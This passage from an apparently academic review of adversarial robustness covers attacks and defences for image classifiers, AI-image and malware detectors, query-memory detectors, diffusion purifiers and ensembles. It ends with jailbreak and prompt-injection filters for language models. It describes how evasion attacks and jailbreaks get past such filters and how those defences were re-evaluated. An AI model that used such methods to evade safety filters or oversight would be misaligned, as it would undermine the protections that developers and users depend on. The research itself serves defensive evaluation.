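These figures probably overstate the threat to an unfamiliar detector, since most of the seven were closely related to others in the group. The most resistant was the only one that classifies small patches of the image separately. Eddoubi and colleagues also tested nine detectors from outside the group. At the same limit, AUC fell by 13% to 28% for seven of these nine, and by 63% and 81% for the other two.

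The measure also makes the attack look stronger because Eddoubi and colleagues altered both real photographs, to look generated, and generated images, to look real. Someone spreading fakes would usually alter only the fakes. The changes were also larger than in most tests, and the researchers do not claim they are invisible. JPEG compression weakened the attack on the CLIP-based detectors, reducing the falls in AUC from 87–98% to 45–67%, but had much less effect on the attacks on convolutional detectors.

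A small test on two commercial services avoided the first of these problems. Of 50 generated images, Sightengine's detector recognised 66% before the attack and none after. Hive's detector recognised 60% before and 44% after. Neither company had given the attacker access to its model. The sample is too small to give precise rates, but the test shows that keeping a model secret does not reliably prevent transfer.

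### Remembering past queries

An attacker without a good substitute can search by querying the target itself. If the service returns a score p(x) for the wrong class he wants, he can estimate its gradient by adding small random changes δ₁, …, δₙ:

∇p(x) ≈ ( p(x + σδ₁)·δ₁ + … + p(x + σδₙ)·δₙ ) / (nσ)

Changes that raise the score get more weight, so the weighted sum of the changes points roughly towards a higher score. The NES attack uses this method. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can query 50 slightly altered copies of each point and use the share that receive the wrong label as the score. With four points per estimate, each step takes 200 queries.

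Nearly all these queries look alike. Chen and colleagues used this to detect the search for an adversarial example, instead of judging each image on its own. Their detector stores a user's past queries as lists of 256 numbers, computed by an encoder E. They trained the encoder to give similar lists to an image and a rotated, shifted or brightened copy of it, and different lists to unrelated images. For each new query x, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries and computes the average distance:

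d(x) = ( ‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(x₅₀)‖ ) / 50

If d(x) is below a threshold, the service bans the account and clears its stored queries, so the attacker has to open another. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if a user sent them in random order.

They then tried to evade the detector by "query blinding", altering each query so that it looks different from the others but still gives the attacker the necessary information. Their best version used an autoencoder trained to produce very different images with the same label. They also tried a mixed attack that used widely spaced queries to train a local substitute model. The table gives the average number of queries and detections per successful attack when the service returned only labels.

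| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES with strong brightness changes | 43% | 24,500 | 481 |
| NES with autoencoder | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Boundary attack with autoencoder | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Local substitute, any wrong class | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The first three attacks triggered one detection every 51 queries, the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison. The autoencoder lengthened the interval to about 138 queries for NES. With ordinary pixel distance instead of the learned encoder, the same attack triggered only 12 detections, so the encoder greatly improved detection.

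Chen and colleagues also estimated how much it would cost to evade the defence. If the service stores the last 10,000 queries, an attacker can avoid a ban by sending 10,000 unrelated images just before each detection. With 97 detections, this takes about 970,000 queries. At Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, one adversarial image would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without the defence. Storing the queries would cost the service less than a tenth of a cent per user each month.

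The attack could cost less than $1,500. Clearing the memory once costs $15, so an attacker who can open a new account for less would do that instead. At $1 per account, 97 bans would add only $97 to the original $20. The $1,500 estimate also assumes that the attacker knows exactly when a ban is coming, but in practice he would have to guess.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a legitimate customer who sent 10,000 ordinary images could also trigger about ten false alarms and lose an account each time. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a lower rate might be necessary. People who send successive video frames or several photographs of the same object would look even more like attackers.

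### Rejecting queries instead of banning accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, wanted a detector that would still work when attackers had plenty of accounts. Blacklight compares each query with those from all users and rejects near-duplicates. It avoids storing or comparing whole images by giving each one a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes disappear.
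2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values.
3. Turn each run into a number with a one-way hash function and a secret random value.
4. Sort the numbers and keep the first 50.

Blacklight rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with the fingerprint of an earlier query. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 overlapping runs of 20. Changing one value affects at most 20 runs, less than 1% of them, so two nearly identical images usually have nearly identical fingerprints. An attacker who doesn't know the secret value cannot predict which runs will end up in the fingerprint.

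Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five query attacks on four image datasets. It detected four of the attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and the boundary attack after an average of 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, between 78% and 100% of attacks still succeeded against the detector designed by Chen and colleagues if the attacker kept switching accounts. That detector can flag at most one query in 51 because it clears its memory after each alarm. Blacklight flagged 69% of queries from the boundary attack and over 96% from the others.

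An attacker could also wait for Blacklight to clear its memory. With one reset a day, the fastest attack needed about three years per image. The attacker could work on many images in parallel, but three years is too long for most frauds.

The tests against attackers who disguised their queries are less convincing. When Li and colleagues shifted each image by up to 10%, two NES attacks succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues still counted these attacks as detected because Blacklight flagged each one at least once. But Blacklight's protection depends on rejecting nearly all of an attacker's queries, and they did not report what share it flagged in these tests. *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents a later query detector, notes that comparisons of raw pixels are sensitive to shifts and rotations.

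In another test, the attacker knew everything about Blacklight except the secret value. He altered each query just enough to stay at the matching threshold, and used up the permitted distortion after 533 queries. Li and colleagues considered the attack impractical, but their fastest ordinary attack typically needed only 760 queries on the same dataset, so a somewhat more efficient search might have succeeded.

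In 2023, Feng and colleagues re-evaluated Blacklight and similar detectors. They found that attackers could use rejections to adjust the size and spacing of their queries until the service accepted them. These adapted attacks succeeded far more often than expected from the designers' tests. Detectors that keep a record of past queries can still stop standard attack software, but the early results do not show that they stop an attacker who knows about them.

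Even a perfect query detector would miss a transferred image that works on the first attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training. On a network trained this way, their best boundary attack succeeded 95% of the time but triggered 391 detections, and their best NES attack succeeded 17% of the time.

### Malware, phishing and the cost of expertise

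Malware authors face a different limit, because a program they modify must still run and do its harm. In 2020, Deqiang Li and Qianmu Li tested ensembles of deep networks for detecting Android malware. Combining networks helped when each was already fairly robust, much as with adversarially trained image classifiers. Attacks that combined several methods still evaded the strengthened detectors.

Attackers can run some searches of this kind without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best. The study's gradient attack is similar but uses the gradient to choose the most promising places to change. Hiding the gradient therefore makes the search less efficient but does not prevent it.

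For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. It considers the benefit of most defences against gradient attacks too small to justify the resources they need in this field. The paper takes its claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients from Apruzzese and colleagues, so the claim is not independent evidence.

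A skilled attacker may need few queries to evade a detector. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last to submit their solution and the third-placed team was the first, so query counts alone don't show how long the attackers took.

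If the contest's organisers had adapted Chen and colleagues' detector to web pages, it could have raised at most six alarms over 320 queries. Clearing its memory after each alarm would have cost the winners at most $90 at Google's price, compared with about $1,500 for the automated attack on a single image. Remembering queries therefore raises costs mainly for attackers who rely on long automated searches, and adds little for an expert who already knows what to change.

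## Diffusion models and multi-resolution ensembles, 2022–2026

Although a company can keep its model's parameters secret, many researchers wanted a defence that would withstand an attacker who has them. From 2022, two new designs seemed to offer this without adversarial training. One cleans each image with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many AI image generators. The other feeds a network several resolutions of an image at once and combines predictions from the network's inner layers. Papers on both designs reported robust accuracies above 70% on CIFAR-10, matching or beating the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

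### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to natural images and teach a network to remove it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used such a model as a filter, which they called DiffPure. It first mixes noise into the attacked image xₐ:

x(t) = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε

Each entry of ε is random with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t rises from 0 to 1. DiffPure stops early, at t = 0.1 for L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, and then returns to t = 0 in small steps of size h:

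x(t − h) = x(t) + ½βh · [ x(t) + 2s(x(t), t) ] + √(βh) · ε′

The network s estimates the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable, β sets the rate at which noise is added or removed, and ε′ is a small amount of fresh noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the resulting image. Neither network was trained on attacks.

The added noise is meant to mask the attacker's change. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.90 at t = 0.1, so the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models usually work with pixel values between −1 and 1, where the standard limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel becomes 0.063. The standard deviation of the noise is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel.

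The comparison looks much worse for the defender when it is made across the whole image. An attack that shifts all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image moves it by about 3.3 along one chosen direction. Random noise spreads over every direction, and its typical size along that one is still only 0.32. A classifier sensitive to that direction would still receive a signal ten times as strong as the noise, so the denoising steps have to remove most of the attack.

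Nie and colleagues proved two results about the method. The first is that the distributions of attacked and natural images grow steadily more alike as noise increases, although this does not show how alike they are at t = 0.1. The second limits the distance between the purified image and the original:

distance ≤ size of the attack + two terms that grow with the amount of noise

More noise also destroys the image, so the defender has to compromise on how much to add. The bound is never smaller than the attack's change to the image, so it does not guarantee that purification brings the image closer to the original.

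The experimental results looked much stronger than the theory. On 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 70.64% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size trained without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure led by 3 to 8 percentage points, depending on the classifier.

DiffPure also seemed to handle kinds of attack that adversarial training had not covered. One network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 49.0% accuracy under them, but only 19.2% under an L2 attack and 4.8% under an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of recolouring them. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks. Nie and colleagues acknowledged that purification was too slow for real-time use.

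### Better gradients

A white-box attacker needs the gradient through every denoising step, but computing it directly means storing all the intermediate results, which usually takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs very little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on how well a numerical solver handles that equation.

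Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced adjoint gradients with a simpler approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed the gradient through a shortened process that fits in memory and used it to attack the full defence. Under PGD averaged over 20 random draws, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the approximation.

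The result also depended on the attack. Even with the better gradients, accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. AutoAttack is less suited to randomised defences than to adversarially trained networks, which usually give the same output for the same input.

Designers of other purifiers had relied on the approximation that defeated PixelDefend in 2018 to test their defences, computing the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. Lee and Kim compared this approximation with gradients computed through the filter itself. ADP and GDMP are two other methods related to diffusion models, and DISCO is a different kind of learned filter.

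| Defence | Filter ignored in the gradient | Gradient through the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes the difference to how each filter changes an image. Blurring and JPEG compression leave most of an image as it was, so an attacker can ignore them when computing the gradient and lose little accuracy. A diffusion model makes larger, structured changes even to a clean image, so ignoring it makes the gradient inaccurate.

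Later tests with exact gradients agree with Lee and Kim's figure. *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure under PGD and 90.49% on clean images. DiffPure did much better under small L2 changes. Lee and Kim measured 79.45% at the usual limit of 0.5, about the same as the best adversarially trained networks in the original comparison.

### What the randomness hides

Nie and colleagues tested a version of DiffPure that runs the diffusion model backwards without fresh noise, so that the same noisy image always gives the same result. This version was slightly more accurate on clean images, but its robust accuracy was 39.86% instead of 70.64%. They took this as a reason to use more randomness, but it could equally mean that the randomness was interfering with the attack.

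*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested diffusion purifiers by giving the attacker the defence's random draws as well as its parameters. It concludes that they rely on randomness to avoid the most effective attack directions and have little ability to remove the attacker's change to the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise reports that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth or redirect the change.

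An attack that averages gradients over random runs of DiffPure works badly if different runs fail under different changes to the input, because the gradients partly cancel. The attacker may then do better by targeting only some of the runs, as Dbouk and Shanbhag found with ensembles that pick one network at random.

*DiffHammer*, a 2024 conference paper by Wang, Fu and colleagues, builds an attack around this idea. At each step, the attack purifies the image ten times and estimates which of those runs a single change could fool together. It gives those runs most of the weight in the gradient. It computes the gradient through only one representative run of the purifier, which makes the attack about ten times faster.

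They also changed how they counted successes. Earlier tests purified each finished adversarial example once, but an attacker trying to pass a login check can submit the same image repeatedly, and DiffPure draws new noise each time. An image that fools 20% of random runs has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under both ways of counting.

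| Attack | Average over ten attempts | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

The second column exaggerates the effect of the attack, because purification alone spoils almost a quarter of unaltered images at least once in ten attempts. A service that keeps a record of past queries can also block resubmission easily; Blacklight, for example, would reject the second copy of an image. For a spam or phishing filter that keeps no such record, the second column is more relevant.

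Wang and colleagues also put purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers, as Nie and colleagues had recommended. One such classifier had a robust accuracy of 60.0% without a purifier. Adding DiffPure lowered the average to 51.75% under the strongest attack, and at most 35.15% of images survived all ten attempts. DiffPure therefore made this classifier less robust, whereas PixelDefend had only failed to help an adversarially trained network.

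### DiffBreak

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the gradient code of all the earlier tests they examined. Some tests averaged over too few random draws. In others, rounding made the gradient calculation use slightly different time steps from the purifier. Tests of guided purifiers, which keep using the input image while they denoise, left out part of the gradient. Kassis and colleagues wrote new code that fixes these errors and can average over up to 128 draws at each step.

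They reported that, with the errors fixed, robust accuracy fell below 17.19% when repeated purifications counted. They also found that DiffHammer and *DiffAttack* (2023), an earlier attack designed for diffusion purifiers, do worse than standard attacks that use correct gradients. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that averaged gradients are the main problem. The two groups disagree about the best way to attack the defence, but both found it much weaker than its designers had.

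Kassis and colleagues also proved that an attack through the whole defence steers the diffusion model towards images that the classifier mislabels. The model's weights do not change, but the attacker's input affects the output of the network s at every step. The argument that purified images must look natural depends on s being accurate on every input, and an attacker can search for inputs where it is not. Gu and Rigazio reached much the same conclusion about their autoencoder in 2014.

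A defender can purify an image many times and take a majority vote. Voting helped somewhat against attacks with an ordinary distortion limit. Kassis and colleagues then used changes that vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels, because the purifier tends to remove sharp changes to single pixels and keep smooth ones. These attacks reduced accuracy to about 0%, even with voting.

That figure is not directly comparable with the 42.54% from *DiffHammer*, because the smooth attack limits the change in the image as measured by a model of perceived similarity, and individual pixels may change by more than 8/255. The result still matters in practice, since an attacker has no reason to respect an L-infinity limit if people do not notice the change. *TARO* (2026) confirms the result on CIFAR-10, reporting 0.0% for a version of DiffPure and for a simpler one-step denoiser. It also presents a new purifier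 that does substantially better, but only its designers have tested it so far.

### Purification in 2025 and 2026

Designers of new purifiers have applied many of these lessons. *NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's recommendations, with 20 random draws per step on 512 images. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients and 20 draws per step. It cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion defences, but still uses AutoAttack for its comparison with adversarial training, which probably makes the comparison favour the purifier.

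The computation required limits who can check such claims. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step needs 4,000 gradients through the whole purifier for every image. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a test on 64 images that took two high-end graphics cards two days. An attack using an approximate gradient that needed little computation had failed completely, leaving 69% accuracy, while the more computationally demanding attack reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1%. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to compute exact gradients with less memory, which may make outside tests more common.

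Simple filters are still much weaker against attackers who know about them, including in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests filters that clean web pages before an AI agent looks at them. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the filter and 8.3% against one who did. With light added noise, it was 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 web-shop pages, so these rates are imprecise, but the drops are far too large to be chance.

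### The same denoiser with a certificate

The defender can also use a diffusion model in a way that does not depend on the quality of anyone's attack. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combines one with randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so earlier versions needed a specially trained classifier or denoiser. A diffusion model already knows how to remove this kind of noise. The method has three steps, which *Beyond Classification* (2025) sets out:

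1. Add random noise to the image, with a standard deviation σ that matches one of the diffusion model's noise levels.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Classify the result with any standard classifier.

The defender repeats this many times and counts the resulting labels. The certified L2 distance is the usual σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of copies that get the most common label. The proof treats the denoiser and classifier as one function and makes no assumption about either, so the certificate holds however an attacker steers the diffusion model. The paper reports better certified accuracy than any earlier method for L2 changes up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on ImageNet.

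DiffPure does almost the same thing to a single copy, without counting how often the answer would change. The certificate depends on that count, which takes a lot of computation because the defender has to estimate p from a sample. If all of 1,000 copies agree, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a distance of 2.46σ. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the distance is 3.81σ, so a hundred times the computation increases the certified distance by only about 55%.

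These certificates cover only small changes. DiffPure's noise level on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a σ of about 0.17 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all received the same label, the certified L2 distance would be only 0.65, whereas an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 distance of 1.74. Stronger noise would increase the certified distance but reduce accuracy.

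Kassis and colleagues object that certificates take too much computation and do not cover larger changes that people still cannot see. *DiffSmooth* (2023) tries to reduce the computation by replacing repeated denoising with several faster predictions around each purified image. The second objection is harder to answer, because a certificate covers only changes within its radius. The smooth attacks in *DiffBreak* fall outside that radius, so they do not contradict any certificate, but certificates do not protect against them.

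### Several resolutions and a robust vote

Ensembles also returned, in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their starting point was human vision. The eye makes constant small movements and sees an object at many levels of sharpness, whereas a classifier gets one still picture. They shrank copies of each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarged them to the original size, and stacked them with the original as a single input. They also applied random noise, a small shift and slight changes in contrast and colour to each of the four versions.

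Their second idea was to use the network's inner layers as members of an ensemble. They trained a small linear classifier on each layer of a large network. When they altered an image of a dog so that the last layer's classifier labelled it a car, the classifiers on most of the earlier layers still labelled it a dog. Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on later ones.

As the tests of DVERGE had shown, however, such low transfer does not mean that fooling all the members together is hard.

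The third idea, CrossMax, is a way of combining the predictions so that one very confident member cannot decide the result. Suppose an attacker has fooled the third of three members:

| Member | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 4 | 20 |

Averaging the scores gives 3.7 for dog, 2.7 for cat and 7.3 for car, so the ensemble predicts "car" and the attack succeeds. CrossMax first subtracts each member's highest score from all of that member's scores, which leaves the third member with −18, −16 and 0. It then subtracts each class's highest remaining value from all of that class's values and takes the median for each class. The results are 0 for dog, −1 for cat and −3 for car, so the ensemble predicts "dog". For inner layers, which differ in quality, CrossMax takes the third-highest value instead of the median.

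Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks and tested them with the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences. Without adversarial training, robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78.13% and 51.28%. The best models on RobustBench at the time reached 73.71% and 42.67%.

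The lead on CIFAR-10 was uncertain because the test used only 128 images. From sampling alone, a figure of 78% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, which is about as large as the claimed lead.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also drew confidence from an attack with no distortion limit. When they used it to turn a blank image into a given class, the result looked like that class to a person. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

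### The re-evaluation and its error

In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr reported an adaptive attack that reduced the defence's accuracy almost to zero. Their result was wrong. Fort (2025) explained in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, each of which measured its distortion from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The changes could therefore add up to 160/255 rather than 8/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days of hearing about it.

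The corrected version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), includes results from a second group that had been testing the defence independently. The seven researchers trained the defence with its designers' public code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
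| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and the second group's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single gain in attack success on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. The attackers replaced it with a plain average, made adversarial examples against that version, and then used them on the original defence. These examples worked better than direct attacks, so CrossMax had mainly been masking the gradient rather than making the ensemble hard to fool.

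An earlier result in *Ensemble everything everywhere* fits this explanation. In a test on ten ordinary networks, CrossMax gave 22% robust accuracy at 4/255, but omitting either of its two subtractions, or reversing their order, gave at most 4%. A plain median also resists a single overconfident member, so it is hard to see why CrossMax should be so much more robust.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the original test. They retrained the network's last layer so that every image would certainly have an adversarial example within the limit, and then ran the designers' attack. It found one for only 60% of images, so its failure to find adversarial examples in the original test cannot show that there were none.

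Fort accepts that the defence has some weakness but argues that it is stronger than these tests suggest. Zhang and colleagues could not test the largest or adversarially trained models, because the designers had not released them. Fort used a larger version with predictions from all 54 layers and measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly limited attacks, though 20% is less than half of the accuracy originally claimed.

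He also objects that some successful attacks change what people see. He showed a lecture audience two altered images, a house that the model classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain, and the audience chose the same labels as the model. This gives a fair reason to question the 8/255 limit on such tiny images, but the audience saw only two pictures and chose from a short list of answers. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, some of the changes were recognisable and others were not.

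To prevent errors like their own, Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial images and use a program independent of the attack to measure each image's distance from the original. This check would have exposed their mistake immediately.

### Comparison with adversarial training

In the strongest tests with an ordinary distortion limit, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure averaged 42.54% accuracy under attack and the multi-resolution ensemble kept 10.9%. The leading adversarially trained model in August 2024 had 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble kept 13.6%, compared with 42.67% for the leading adversarially trained model. Newer entries may have raised the top leaderboard scores since then, and only a stronger attack could have lowered them.

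The leaders' figures come from AutoAttack, a weaker test than the purpose-built attacks on the other two defences, so the true gap may be somewhat smaller. The gap is unlikely to disappear, because AutoAttack is usually within a few points of the best known attack on adversarially trained networks. Purification could still help against attacks not covered by adversarial training. But DiffPure's good results against such attacks were measured with the same adjoint gradients that had overstated its L-infinity robustness by more than 27 points.

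### Automating the attacks

Each of these corrections took months of specialist work, so it would help if AI systems could make them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models could defeat published defences without human help. Their best agent defeated 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger language model defeated 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. These rates date from March 2025 and are probably too low for current systems, because language models have become much better at programming since then.

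## Filters in front of language models, 2023–2026

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, called jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. In a related attack, prompt injection, someone plants instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for a user. From 2023, researchers and companies adapted detection to both problems, using filters that check the prompt, the model's answer or both.

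Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) explained in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that an attacker can change a pixel by a tiny amount but can only replace a word with another word, and so cannot follow a gradient in small steps when attacking text. They allowed the automated attack in their tests 513,000 model evaluations, whereas one gradient computation can be enough to fool an image classifier.

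Text also has no agreed distortion limit. An attacker can write anything that fits into the model's input, because the prompt does not have to look innocent to a person. Jain and colleagues suggested limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. Without a distance between inputs, robust accuracy has no direct equivalent, and Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification does not apply directly.

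An image detector can only look for signs of manipulation, because an altered picture of the digit 3 is harmless in itself. A filter on a language model can also look for dangerous content, however the attacker obtained it.

### Perplexity filters

The earliest filters looked for manipulation. Automated attacks often added a string of unrelated words and symbols to a request, and such strings have a high perplexity. For a text of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words,

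perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If two tokens have probabilities of 1/10 and 1/1,000, their perplexity is 100, the same as if the model had been choosing among 100 equally likely tokens each time. PixelDefend's detector had scored images in much the same way, pixel by pixel.

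Jain and colleagues set the filter's threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let them all through. It caught at least 99% of the same requests after the automated attack added its string. A second version that checked the text in windows of ten tokens caught all the altered requests.

Jain and colleagues then changed the attack to keep perplexity low, and it mostly stopped working. The most successful version they describe fooled the model 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% of attempts could do both. An image attack would normally have done both easily. But 32% is still a high rate if the attacker can try again, and they warned that better search methods for text could remove the defender's advantage.

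False alarms were a more immediate problem, as the plain filter wrongly flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter 9%. Jain and colleagues thought these were too many prompts to reject outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

Alon and Kamfonas studied the same kind of attack in 2023. They found that nearly 90% of the machine-made strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). To reduce false alarms, they trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length. They claimed success only against statistically unusual strings, which excludes most handwritten jailbreaks.

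Perplexity measures how predictable a text is and is a poor guide to its meaning. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The typo raises the figure far more than reversing the meaning does. A perplexity filter can therefore pass a fluent request however harmful it is, and can block harmless text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that such a filter worked extremely well on unreadable attack strings but poorly on readable ones, and warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics.

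Even some automated attacks leave perplexity almost unchanged. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one such attack raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 texts. Perplexity also varied so much among ordinary texts that any threshold would have misclassified many texts.

Pratap and colleagues tested the filter on fluent, publicly available jailbreaks. It flagged none in 3,000 trials, even though the prompts were not designed to evade it. The trials reused only 100 prompts, so the effective sample is smaller than 3,000.

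### Rewriting the prompt

Other defences alter the prompt to destroy any text an attacker has added, as the image filters of 2017 and 2018 did with altered images. Jain and colleagues had one language model paraphrase each prompt before another answered it. This cut the attack's success rate on one model from 79% to 5%, the same rate as without the added string. It made little difference on a model that already answered 95% of harmful requests. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 10% to 15%, and an attacker who knew the paraphrasing model's parameters could bypass it.

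SmoothLLM resembles randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its designers proved a guarantee that holds if a small number of character changes is enough to break the attack. This condition suits machine-made strings, whose success rate fell below 1% when SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters. But a fluent request keeps its meaning despite a few typos, and when Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on fluent jailbreaks, the random changes made the attacks succeed more often.

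### Filters trained on written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two filters that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained to recognise harmful content. Both filters are language models. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the guarded model writes it and stops the answer if the estimated chance of harm becomes too high.

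The training starts from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Questions about common medicines are permitted, for example, but questions about how to get restricted chemicals are not. A language model writes examples of both kinds, and the developers create more by translating and rewording these examples and applying known jailbreak techniques to them. This is close to adversarial training of a detector, but with a much wider variety of attacks than the image researchers used.

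Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype against human attackers. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. The participants knew how the system was built. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

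None of the 113 submitted reports showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One seemed to, but a deployment mistake had let the model keep writing briefly after the filter flagged its answer. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for practical use.

The researchers then trained a more permissive system with smaller classifiers and a new constitution covering chemical weapons. In automated tests on 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques held out of its training, it blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computation. This version was practical, but it had faced only a fixed set of attacks, some of them designed to get past classifiers, rather than the thousands of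 hours of human attack that the earlier, impractical version had withstood.

A pass in the human test also means less than high robust accuracy does for an image classifier, because an attacker had to succeed on all ten questions. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question in at least half the detail. Sharma and colleagues justify the standard by arguing that a dangerous project has many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, he gets all ten only 0.6% of the time. Independence is doubtful, though, because a method that works on one question often works on similar ones.

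### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. The new filter therefore reads the prompt and the answer together.

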